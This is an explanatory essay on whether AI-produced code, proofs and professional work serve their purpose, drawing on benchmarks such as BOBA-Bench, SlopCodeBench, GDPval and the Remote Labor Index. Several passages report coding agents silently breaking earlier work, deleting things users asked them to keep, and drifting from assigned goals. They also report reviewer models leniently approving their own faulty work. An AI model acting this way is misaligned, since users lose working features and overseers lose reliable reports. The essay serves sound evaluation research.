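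For some work, the alternative to AI review is no review at all. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which many AI-written pull requests received no review. In such cases, even an AI reviewer that misses most faults is useful, as long as nobody treats its approval as proof and its false alarms don't take up too much time.

AI reviewers can also catch faults that people's tests miss. Every violating version in SpecGuardBench had passed the original project's tests, yet the agents' checks caught 65% to 82% of them and cost an average of $0.43 to $1.79 per task. But people still catch problems that AI reviewers miss. For example, OpenAI's engineers found more weak tests than its agents did.

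It is harder to show that AI review can replace human review. In spring 2026, Meta began letting some developers release changes after checking them with ARCTIC instead of waiting for a colleague's approval. Maddila and colleagues report no defects attributed to these changes, but developers later reversed 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of changes under the usual process. Both rates are low, and teams chose whether to take part, so the new process may not have caused the difference. But ARCTIC was supposed to select the safer changes, so their reversal rate should have been lower than usual.

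## Does a long project still serve its purpose when each step was accepted?

Most of the checks described so far cover one piece of work, but users often give an AI system dozens of requests in a row, each building on the last. Suppose the clinic, after getting its reminder tool, asks the AI to add messages in other languages, offer cancelled appointments to patients on the waiting list, and send surveys after each visit. Every feature passes its tests, and a receptionist approves each one.

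The whole tool can still fail the clinic. No feature limits the total number of messages, so a patient with two appointments and a place on the waiting list might get five in a day and block the clinic's number. Later changes can also break earlier ones. If an agent tidies the patient records and deletes the dates when receptionists added each phone number, the program can no longer identify the newest one. By the fifteenth request, the agent may have only the latest instruction and the code, neither of which mentions missed appointments.

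### Requirements that belong to no single part

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 models on 61 tasks, each of which develops one feature in two to eight stages. The tests at each stage also cover everything the user asked for earlier. In a task based on the drawing program Excalidraw, the user asks for a menu that creates connected shapes, and later asks for the connecting lines to reroute when someone drags a shape. An agent that gets the rerouting right still fails if the menu no longer works.

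Of the requirements that agents had already met, 11.4% failed a later check. On the tasks that no model completed, 32.4% of the failures came from parts of the program that held conflicting versions of the same information, compared with 2.6% on tasks that some models solved. In 75.3% of unsuccessful runs, agents skipped a relevant check of what the user would do, or tested a helper or stand-in instead. For example, an agent might test a new internal function while the live service still uses the old one. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) targets the same weakness with visible tests that use features one at a time and hidden tests that combine them.

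Working in stages isn't itself the problem. Agents completed 40.3% of Feng and colleagues' tasks when they got all the requirements at once, 51.6% when the requirements came in stages, and 64.1% when the user also reported failures.

### How small failure rates add up

If each step of a project has a 4% chance of going wrong, the chance that 20 steps all go right is

0.96<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.44

So fewer than half of such projects finish without a mistake. For 90% to do so, the failure rate would have to fall to about 0.5% per step.

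This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of a failure at another. In 100 projects of 20 steps each, a 4% failure rate would mean 80 failures among the 2,000 steps. If those failures occur at random, about 44 projects have none. If they all occur in ten very hard projects, 90 have none. If no project has more than one failure, only 20 have none. The calculation also ignores repairs, so it gives the chance that no step fails, not the chance that the final product works.

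### Twenty requests in a row

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested coding agents on BOBA-Bench, a benchmark of 280 chains of 20 requests each, built from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request covers a change that the project's developers once made. The agent starts each request in a new conversation, with the code it left after the previous one. Hidden tests check the code after each request, but the agent never sees the results and doesn't know that more requests will follow. Ten models attempted each chain eight times.

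A chain is complete if the final code passes the tests for all 20 requests and the project's original tests. The agents completed 51% of the chains on average, from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. Cuadron and Gupta report much higher success rates for single requests.

| What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|
| One request, taken singly | 95% on average |
| One request within a chain | 66% to 84%, depending on the model |
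| A whole chain, judged by the final code | 51% on average |
| A whole chain in which no request failed and nothing broke along the way | 39% on average |

The 95% appears to describe requests that agents started from the developers' own code, when all earlier work was known to function. Within a chain, they start from the agent's own earlier work. Most of the drop to between 66% and 84% seems to come from earlier failures that had not been fixed. Across all the models, 73% of requests within chains left every test passing, 18% caused no new failure but left an earlier one in place, and only 8.6% caused a new failure. The rate for whole chains is lower still because every part must work at the end.

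Failures clustered in chains that had already gone wrong. As a result, 39% of chains had no failures, compared with the roughly 17% expected if each request had failed independently at a rate of 8.6%. The same calculation is much more accurate when it uses the rate at which chains had their *first* failure, which was between 3% and 6% per request. With that rate, it predicted each model's share of chains without failures to within three percentage points.

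In 38.5% of first failures, the agent's change passed every test for the new request and broke only something that had worked before. Anyone who tested just the latest request would have accepted the change. GPT-5.6 did this on cleo, a library for building command-line programs. It had added three decorators, which are markers that programmers attach to a function. Two of them turned the function into a command even when used alone. The next request was to let programmers combine the decorators. The agent could no longer see the conversation in which it had added them. It saw in the project's history that they were new, concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve", and redesigned them. The decorators then worked in combination, but the two that had worked alone no longer did.

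### Is the code bad, or did nobody check it?

An agent might do worse on a chain because its own code is hard to build on, or because the code contains mistakes that nobody has found. Cuadron and Gupta tested these explanations separately.

To test the effect of authorship, agents received the same request on two versions of a project, one written by the developers and one by the agent. Both versions had passed every test so far. Across 11 models, success was only about 1 percentage point lower on the agents' code. The comparison may slightly understate the gap, because it leaves out projects where an agent never produced a fully verified version (40 to 64 of the 140 projects, depending on the model).

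To test the effect of checking, Cuadron and Gupta let five models continue after a mistake as if the work had passed. The next request then failed about 27% of the time, compared with 9% after verified work, not counting the original mistake again. Some of this difference arose because difficult requests tend to follow one another. They therefore had three of the models try the same requests on the developers' code, where the models failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often than on their own faulty code. The smallest of these differences, for Claude Fable 5, could be due to chance. Together, the experiments suggest that unchecked mistakes do much more damage than the fact that an AI wrote the code.

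The agents rarely noticed these mistakes. They ran tests before 97% of submissions, but work that passed their own tests still failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, barely less than the 8.6% for all work.

Asking another agent to review the finished work didn't help much either. Ten models reviewed equal numbers of correct and incorrect implementations and were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven of them accepted at least 77% of the incorrect work. The other three, all OpenAI models, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct work. These three were far more lenient with their own work, accepting 68% to 82% of their own faulty implementations and 37% to 52% of other models'. The reviews were difficult because each faulty implementation had already got past the agent that wrote it.

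### What one message from outside can do

In another experiment, the agent got a message after each failed request except the last, and had one chance to repair its work. The message said that external verification had failed, but not why. The average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 points across the ten models, and for three of them it could have been due to chance. But the repairs also increased the share of chains in which the agent broke something that had worked, by 3 to 9 points.

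Agents repaired more of their mistakes when the message named the failing tests. In tests with GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, the repair rate rose from about 30% with the bare message to 46–47% with the more specific one. This fits with *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), which found that software agents overlook their own mistakes but recover when their environment gives them enough feedback.

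A user could send the same kind of message after trying a feature and finding that it doesn't work, but would miss some faults that the hidden tests catch. Users may also complain about correct work. In a trial with two models, wrongly rejecting one in ten correct submissions reduced completion by at most 2 points, but rejecting half of correct submissions cancelled most of the benefit.

### Conformity is not purpose

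Cuadron and Gupta state that BOBA-Bench measures "fixed-test correctness, not user intent". A language model wrote the requests from the developers' tests, with instructions to leave out anything the tests didn't check, even if the developers had mentioned it. The requests therefore describe what the code must do and contain little about why anyone wanted it. An agent could complete all 20 requests and still leave the project's users with something they don't need.

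A failed chain may also be less serious than it looks. When an AI judge re-examined doubtful cases, it attributed 795 of the 4,787 failures, or 17%, to tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it. No person has checked these labels, which all came from a single model. Many of the projects are small, and a request in a chain of 20 may not depend on the one before it.

### How an agent loses sight of the goal

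Each request in BOBA-Bench starts a new conversation, so the model loses the earlier conversation by design. Keeping the conversation seems to help. In earlier runs where one conversation covered the whole chain, Claude Fable 5 completed all 20 requests without a failure in 66% of chains, compared with 36% in the first attempts with new conversations. The measures are similar but not identical, and the runs may have differed in other ways.

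In a long conversation, an agent may gradually depart from its original goal, which researchers call *goal drift*. *Technical Report* (2025) evaluated language-model agents and found that all of them tended to drift more when they had to adapt over a long period and something in their surroundings pushed them towards another goal.

Newer agents resist this pressure better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models told to maximise the profits of an imaginary hedge fund kept to that goal even under pressure. But they often drifted when given the record of a weaker agent that had drifted. This could matter on a long project, where a team may start with a cheap model and later pass its history to a better one.

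An instruction can also lose its influence without any competing goal. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes guidance that a user gave once. Twenty turns later, the model could still read the guidance, but its visible reasoning never mentioned it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examined 20,574 real programming sessions and attributed 4.3% of the problems to agents failing to carry forward earlier decisions. In some cases, an agent deleted something the developer had asked it to keep. The figure may be too low if developers didn't notice some of these failures.

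*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* found that performance fell by 39% when instructions came in pieces. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against applying this figure to coding work, because the experiment didn't include agents that use tools and edit files. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the models are capable enough but misread vague requests. Performance fell much less when another system rewrote the user's messages as explicit instructions.

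Changing requirements don't always cause trouble. *SpecPath* (2026) compared coding agents that received the final requirements directly with agents that reached the same requirements through a series of revisions. Their success rates were 78.8% and 78.7%, respectively. But what the agents had to build stayed clear throughout the test, so the result doesn't show that an agent will remember a purpose that the final requirements leave out.

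### Does quality decline with each change?

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents repeatedly extend their own programs. One of its measures, erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overcomplicated functions. Each function counts as

complexity × √(lines of code)

where complexity is the number of independent paths through the function, and more than ten is too many. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, which counts as 200, and ten small functions that count as 12 each. Its erosion is 200 ÷ 320, or about 63%.

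Erosion increased in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the human projects that Orlanski and colleagues examined. On one problem, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's code grew from 38 lines to 240. Instructions to avoid common faults improved the code at the start, but in most cases it deteriorated about as fast as it did without them.

Cuadron and Gupta found that agents' verified code is nearly as good to build on as human code. They measured whether the next request succeeded, usually in a small project, whereas Orlanski and colleagues measured how the code was structured, so the findings don't necessarily conflict. Untidy code may not stop an agent from adding the next feature, but the people who maintain it will have to understand it.

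Other kinds of work can deteriorate faster. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields. The models made edits in pairs, where the second edit should exactly reverse the first. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into one file per category and then merge the files again. After 20 edits, the three best models had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content. Python code was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving it.

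Simple compounding is only a rough guide here too. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.8% after two edits. If it had kept losing the same proportion every two edits, it would have scored 72% after 20, but it scored 81%. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may score higher.

### Keeping the purpose in writing

The simplest precaution is to keep a short, current document that the agent reads before every request. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends combining all accepted decisions and open questions into one specification that explicitly replaces earlier discussion. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) suggests limiting the document to 1,500 words, or 15 minutes of reading, and giving it to two engineers or models to compare what they build, because any visible difference reveals an ambiguity.

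Both recommendations concern specifications, which can be clear and complete without giving a reason for the work. The clinic's document should therefore begin by stating the intent, which is for patients to miss fewer appointments without creating more work for receptionists or sending so many messages that people block the number. It should also list the assumptions behind the design, such as that the newest mobile number is usually the right one. An agent that reads this before tidying the records has a reason to keep the dates. But someone at the clinic has to be responsible for the document. If the agent updates it after every change, the statement of intent could gradually turn into a description of whatever the agent has built.

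Traceability lets a team compare new work with that document. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026) describes a tool that automates part of this comparison. When a run ends with something missing, the tool quotes the words in the goal or specification that show the gap and finds the line they came from, so a person can check it. It reports a run as "done" only if no human decision is pending. Before the agent builds a proposed feature, the clinic should also try to link it to the statement of purpose, and ask why it wants the feature if nobody can.

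### Trying the whole product at milestones

Cuadron and Gupta advise users to try each feature before asking for anything that depends on it. In their experiments, an agent that had repaired a mistake did as well on the next request as one that had never made it. Waiting is riskier, since in Feng and colleagues' study, agents told that a stage had failed got everything working again within two attempts only 15.4% of the time.

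Trying one feature at a time won't reveal that a patient gets five messages a day, so the clinic also needs trials of the whole tool. With a 4% failure rate per request, a thorough trial after every five requests would find a fault about 18% of the time, and the team would have at most five changes to search. A single trial after 20 requests would find at least one fault 56% of the time, and later work might already depend on the faulty change. Each trial should be a user acceptance test that covers the oldest features as well as the newest.

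It helps to decide what a finished product must do before the agent starts work. *What it Takes for Coding Agents to Complete Large Software Tasks* (Luan, 2026) describes an experiment at Factory, a company that makes coding agents. An agent had to recreate gdal, a large program for processing map data, without seeing its code. Working alone, it reproduced 36% of the program's behaviour and stopped because it judged the work complete. In a second run, a separate agent first studied the original program and wrote hundreds of checks. The agent writing the new program never saw these checks and was told only which areas were weak. This version reproduced 90%.

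Factory ran each version once, and the arrangement with separate agents used far more time. With one model, the time rose from 8.5 hours to 96. The agents could also find the right answer for any case by running the original program, while the clinic's only comparable standard is whether patients turn up.

None of these studies tests whether milestone trials keep a project serving its purpose, so the case for them rests on indirect evidence and engineers' long experience. The clinic would also have to wait months to see a reliable change in missed appointments. In the meantime, it could watch for signs of trouble, such as patients blocking the number or receptionists going back to phoning people themselves.

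## Can a verified proof answer the wrong question?

The clinic must wait months to learn whether its tool works, but a mathematician can often learn within hours whether a proof is correct if it is written in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Once Lean has accepted a proof, local correctness is hardly ever in doubt, but people still have to decide whether the proved statement is the one they wanted. This makes mathematics a good place to study fitness for purpose.

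### What Lean checks

A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof. A small program called the kernel checks every step of the proof against the rules of logic, regardless of who wrote the proof or whether anyone can follow it. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from its definitions and a few standard axioms. An author can cheat by adding an axiom or by using the keyword `sorry`, which makes Lean accept a step without proof. But Lean can list every theorem's axioms and unproved steps.

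Lean can't check whether the statement means what its author intended. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls this check the crucial part of verification that people must still do. It takes much less reading than checking the proof would, but the reader has to cover every definition the statement depends on. Some of Lean's conventions are also surprising. For natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 and any number divided by 0 as 0.

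A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that an accompanying proof in ordinary language is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The argument factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is −1 when *x* is 0. The correct factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When told to turn the argument into a Lean proof, the model used the correct factors. Lean accepted the proof, even though the original argument was wrong.

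### Three versions of one theorem

A *misformalisation* is a formal statement that does not match the intended meaning of the informal one. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) gives an example based on the extreme value theorem: "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." On the real line, a compact set is bounded and includes its edges, such as the numbers from 0 to 1 inclusive. The paper gives three versions in Lean for a continuous function *f* on a compact set *K*.

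| Version | What it states | Can anyone prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| A | If *K* is not empty, some point *x* in *K* has *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) for every *y* in *K* | Yes, this is the extreme value theorem |
| B | The same, without "if *K* is not empty" | No, it is false |
| C | If *K* is not empty, then for every *y* in *K* there is some *x* in *K* with *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) | Yes, in one line |

Version B fails because the empty set counts as compact and has no points, so it has no highest one. Version C changes only the order of "some *x*" and "every *y*", but that makes it trivially true. Every point is at least as high as itself, so one can always choose *x* = *y*. Even the function *f*(*x*) = *x* on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies the conclusion of C, but it has no maximum, because one can always move closer to 1.

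Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements. Someone who tries to prove B will get stuck and may notice the mistake, but a proof of C succeeds immediately.

Version B is the most literal translation of the three. The English sentence omits the condition that the set is nonempty, because mathematicians take it for granted. A good translator has to add it, much as the coding agent should have made the password reset link single-use without being told. Version A isn't a perfect match either, since it covers only sets of real numbers and the theorem holds for compact sets in general.

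It would help if a computer could compare a formal statement with the intended one. Mohammad and Sheikh define a formal statement as faithful if it is provably equivalent to one that competent mathematicians would accept. But any two proved theorems are provably equivalent, because each can be proved without assuming the other. By this definition, C is a faithful version of A. Their software avoids this problem in practice. It tests whether a statement implies the consequences it should, using simple proof methods and at most 30 seconds per test, so it often can't prove a consequence without using the statement. A stronger prover could, and the test would then reveal less.

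In a pilot study, Mohammad and Sheikh found that 19% of one AI system's formalisations in graduate-level analysis changed the meaning of the original. Some of the paper's other figures contradict each other, so the 19% is at best a rough guide.

People can catch many misformalisations with simple checks. They can try a statement on the smallest cases, such as the empty set, and on cases where the conclusion ought to fail. They can also look at which assumptions the proof used. The one-line proof of C never uses the assumptions that *f* is continuous and *K* is compact, which strongly suggests that it doesn't prove the extreme value theorem.

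### Correct answers to questions Erdős did not ask

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom has collected on a website. In December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini model, on the 700 problems the site listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and its own AI verifier selected 212 as potentially correct. Mathematicians then graded these but could not give a clear verdict on 12, some of which answered open-ended questions. They graded the other 200 as follows.

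| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a reading that missed Erdős's intent | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, and for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Anyone who checked only the mathematics would have wrongly accepted 50 of the 63 mathematically correct answers, or 79%. Feng and colleagues call these 50 "technically valid but mathematically vacuous", and many were trivial.

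Most of the misreadings came from technical terms with more than one accepted meaning. Bloom's site explains which meanings it uses, but the team had not given Aletheia those explanations, so these misreadings were not entirely its fault. In other cases, the website or Erdős's own papers had left something out or copied it wrongly, which made the problem too easy. The site had copied Problem 75 accurately from one of Erdős's papers, and Aletheia correctly solved it as written. Outside experts then found that Erdős's statement in that paper was not the problem he had intended.

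Checking proofs for correctness tends to select those that answer a misread problem. Most of the 700 problems are hard, and an agent that reads a hard problem correctly will usually fail to solve it. If it misreads the problem as an easy one, it has a good chance of producing a correct proof, which then passes the check. The 79% therefore doesn't mean that Aletheia misread four problems in five.

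Lean would have caught errors among the 137 wrong answers. If Aletheia had also written the formal statements, Lean would not have caught the 50 vacuous answers, since their proofs were correct. It could have helped if an expert had written each statement in Lean beforehand, because the expert would have had to choose between the possible meanings. But the expert could still have copied Erdős's mistake in problem 75.

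Finding out what Erdős meant and whether anyone had already answered him took the team longer than checking the proofs. The count of new solutions found by Aletheia alone was once as high as nine but is four in the latest version of the paper, and two of those solve only part of a problem. The other nine of the 13 were already in the literature. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the share of wrong proofs is out of date, but a better prover could still waste effort on a badly stated problem.

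### Settling the question first

Nobody can ask Erdős, who died in 1996, which version he wanted. For problem 728, other mathematicians had to decide. The problem concerns factorials, where *n*! means 1 × 2 × … × *n*. Read one way, it asks whether there are infinitely many whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n* such that

*a*! *b*! divides *n*! (*a* + *b* − *n*)!

where *a* and *b* are each at least some small fraction ε of *n*, and *a* + *b* exceeds *n* by more than a constant times log *n*.

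This version has a trivial answer. If *a* = *n*, both expressions equal *n*! *b*!, so the first divides the second. For example, with *n* = 10, *a* = 10 and *b* = 5, both are 10! × 5!. Erdős is very unlikely to have posed a problem that can be solved by setting two variables equal.

Contributors to Bloom's site reconstructed a more plausible version, in which *a* and *b* both lie between ε*n* and (1 − ε)*n*, which rules out *a* = *n*. This version also requires the excess *a* + *b* − *n* to lie between two chosen multiples of log *n*. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's proof-writing system, Aristotle, produced a Lean proof that infinitely many such numbers exist for any choice of two positive multiples.

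Feng and colleagues count this among the problems that AI has solved on its own, but Kevin Barreto, a member of the group who helped obtain the proof, stresses how closely it follows earlier human arguments. AI systems produced the proof, but it counts as an answer to Erdős because people first agreed on a question worth answering. Their reconstruction of his question could be wrong. If somebody found a letter in which Erdős explained the problem differently, the Lean proof would still be correct, but the problem might be open again.

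### The Navier–Stokes problem

In September 2026, a similar question arose about one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and this time the person who had written the official description was available to comment. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* − ν∆*u* + ∇*p* = *f*, and ∇ · *u* = 0

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (how thick the fluid is) and *f* is any outside force, such as gravity. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time, which they call *breakdown* or *blow-up*. Real fluids can't do that, so a breakdown would show that the equations stop describing them.

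The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the official description of the problem in 2000 and asked for a proof of any one of four statements.

| | Fluid fills all of space | Fluid repeats in every direction, like a wallpaper pattern |
|---|---|---|
| With no outside force, every smooth start leads to motion that stays smooth for ever | A | B |
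| Some smooth start and some smooth outside force lead to breakdown | C | D |

A and C can both be true, even though they look like opposites. The opposite of A is that some fluid breaks down with no force acting on it. Proving this would also prove C, because a force of zero is smooth. But a proof in which the breakdown depends on a force would prove C and leave A undecided.

OpenAI proved statements C and D. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company gave statements A and B to some groups of AI agents and C and D to others. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

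The theorem in OpenAI's paper starts with a fluid at rest. A smooth force acts on it within a limited region, and the fluid forms a vortex that shrinks, stretches and spins ever faster. The fluid's speed grows without limit as time approaches 1, although its total energy stays finite. The paper concludes that no solution with this force and starting state can stay smooth forever with limited energy, which is what C requires.

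### The letter of the problem and its purpose

Under the official wording, this settles the matter. Fefferman offered the four statements to give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem", so he evidently thought a breakdown with a smooth force was close enough to what mathematicians wanted. He told Quanta Magazine he was "thrilled that the problem was solved".

Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most specialists think of the problem without a force, because they want to know whether a fluid can break down through its own motion. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, accepted that the Clay problem was settled but said that "the main problem for the Navier-Stokes equations is not". Diego Córdoba, who with Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the approach that OpenAI's agents built on, defended the version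 with a force because "all fluids we know of are under some kind of external force".

Córdoba's reply is true of forces in general, but nobody expects this particular force to occur in a river, because someone has to construct it specifically to make the fluid break down. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that it is more interesting to study a fluid without walls, because if a fluid breaks down inside a container, the walls may be responsible, but without them "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". One could prefer the unforced problem for the same reason, since a force may also be responsible for the breakdown.

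Later work clarified the force's role. On 17 September, three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method could never work without a force. In November, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026) showed that the force can be as weak as one likes if the fluid is already moving at the start. The force also fades extremely quickly near the point and time of the breakdown. The fluid can therefore reach unlimited speed without a strong force, and the proof has more to do with the fluid's own motion than the word "loophole" suggests. But the method still needs some force, however weak, so it can't prove that a fluid breaks down without one.

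Howlett's claim that the AI found and exploited a loophole seems unfair to the agents. Fefferman put statement C in the official description, and OpenAI told a group of agents to work on C and D. The agents did what they were asked, unlike the coding agents that wrote a working demo page and neglected the library. The disagreement is between the stated intent, which includes C, and the purpose many experts had in mind when they discussed the problem. A person who had proved C in 2010 would have faced the same objection.

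OpenAI could have described its result more carefully. Its announcement opens by calling the result "a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem." It explains that the fluid has a force applied to it and names statements C and D, but doesn't mention that the unforced question was still open. Readers who knew only the headline could easily have thought that question was settled.

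### What happened next

The unforced question, which Silvestre had called the main one, stayed open for only about ten more weeks. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) reported on 20 November that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had proved breakdown without a force, with heavy use of AI and a formalisation in Lean. They took a different approach, using a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats its own pattern at smaller and smaller scales, and then proving that an exact solution exists close to it.

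The Clay Mathematics Institute has not ruled on whether OpenAI's proof meets the terms of the prize, and OpenAI does not intend to claim it. The institute's prize rules (2022) require a solution to have "satisfactorily answered the questions raised by the Problem's official description", and the institute alone decides whether it has. The reference to the official description favours a literal reading, but "satisfactorily" leaves room for judgment. The institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published three days after OpenAI's, said that the problem "has apparently been settled" and that the evaluation would be "deliberately unhurried".

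The Clay Mathematics Institute has since described the principles behind the rules as "both correctness and the broad acceptance that flows from understanding" (*Millennium Prize Problems Update*, 4 December 2026). Lean can establish correctness, but for broad acceptance mathematicians need an argument they can read. Bastounis and colleagues found that OpenAI's paper and its Lean code do not always match. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function (its rates of change, the rates of change of those, and so on), while the corresponding Lean theorem requires five. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, but the mismatch means the Lean check doesn't establish that it is correct. People have had to do some of the work of making the proof readable. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) completes a two-part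 account of OpenAI's proof that was written only for that purpose and claims no new mathematics.

The need is greater for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge used an internal AI model to prove a generalised form of it, and Tao describes the result as an enormous proof that exists only in Lean. The hypothesis can be stated in one sentence, and its meaning has been settled for more than a century, so there is little risk that the proof answers the wrong question. But mathematicians also hoped to learn from a proof why the hypothesis is true, so somebody has to extract the argument from the code.

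## How is other professional work judged against a client's need?

Lean can at least verify that a mathematical proof is correct, but no program can do this for a floor plan, a sales forecast or an advertisement, so researchers usually ask people to judge how well AI systems do such work. The results depend heavily on the kind of work and the question asked. The same AI model scored 84.9% in one large evaluation and 6.3% in another.

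### GDPval: experts compare the work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's collection of 1,320 professional tasks from 44 occupations, in fields such as law, nursing and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on work they had done. Each task has a request, usually reference files, and the professional's own finished work, such as a report, spreadsheet or slide presentation. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

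For 220 of these tasks, other professionals from the same occupation judged the AI systems' work. They saw the request, the files and at least two unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the pieces. According to Gizmodo, they could rank one piece as better than, as good as, or worse than another. Each comparison took over an hour. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which they judged its work at least as good as the human's.

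The graders considered structure, style and relevance as well as accuracy. Some may have guessed which work came from an AI system, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Agreement between graders was 71%, with half credit given when only one of them called a tie, so a single verdict is weak evidence, as with the maintainers' reviews of code.

In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest at 47.6%, and GPT-5 scored about 39%. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 80.3%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

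OpenAI's later announcements don't repeat the comparison with human professionals. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead reports GDPval-AA v2, a version of the benchmark adapted by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It uses Elo, a rating system from chess that ranks competitors against each other. Claude Fable 5 had 1,760 points, GPT-5.6 Sol 1,748 and GPT-5.5 1,494. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, and the results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* don't include GDPval. The scores show that models have improved since GPT-5.5, but not how often their work now matches a professional's.

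Work that loses a comparison may still be usable. OpenAI asked other experts to review GPT-5's work on tasks where it had lost to a human's. They considered about 29% of this work unfit for use, including about 3% with catastrophic failures, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In another 23% of cases, they thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's. The rest, nearly half, was acceptable but weaker. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of the time, so if the work that didn't lose was usable, no more than about 18% of all its work was unfit for use.

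### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) consists of 240 whole projects, most of them jobs that freelancers had already done. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI assembled it (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). It covers 23 categories of work, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The projects took professionals 28.9 hours on average, although half took 11.5 hours or less. Each project includes a brief, the client's files and the professional's finished work.

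Mazeika and colleagues first tried a list of criteria for each project, but found that work could satisfy the list and still fall short of professional standards. They therefore told evaluators to judge as a reasonable client would. The evaluators, who were trained workers and subject experts, compared the AI system's work with the professional's and chose one of three verdicts:

- The AI work satisfies the brief less well or is of much lower quality, so a reasonable client would not accept it.
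- It satisfies the brief as well and "would be accepted by a reasonable client as the commissioned work".
- It meets that standard and is also better overall than the professional's work.

An evaluator may think a client would accept the work even though it is slightly worse than the professional's, but none of these verdicts quite fits that opinion.

Three evaluators judge each piece of work, and the majority decides. Each evaluator takes 11 minutes on average, with a limit of about 20. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that get either of the two favourable verdicts.

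Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. High agreement is easy to reach when nearly everything fails, and two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. But many of the failures were obvious, such as videos that lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. About 18% of the AI work included corrupted files, and 36% was incomplete.

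In the first results, from October 2025, Manus had the highest automation rate, at 2.5% (six of 240 projects), and GPT-5 reached 1.7%. In the July 2026 results, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% (38 of 240 projects), Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 had earlier reported 16.1% for Fable 5 in *AI打工大排行* (2026), when evaluators had covered only 218 of the projects.

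The rise came partly from better models and partly from the resources the agents had. The Center for AI Safety gave them up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run.

### Why the scores are so different

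| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
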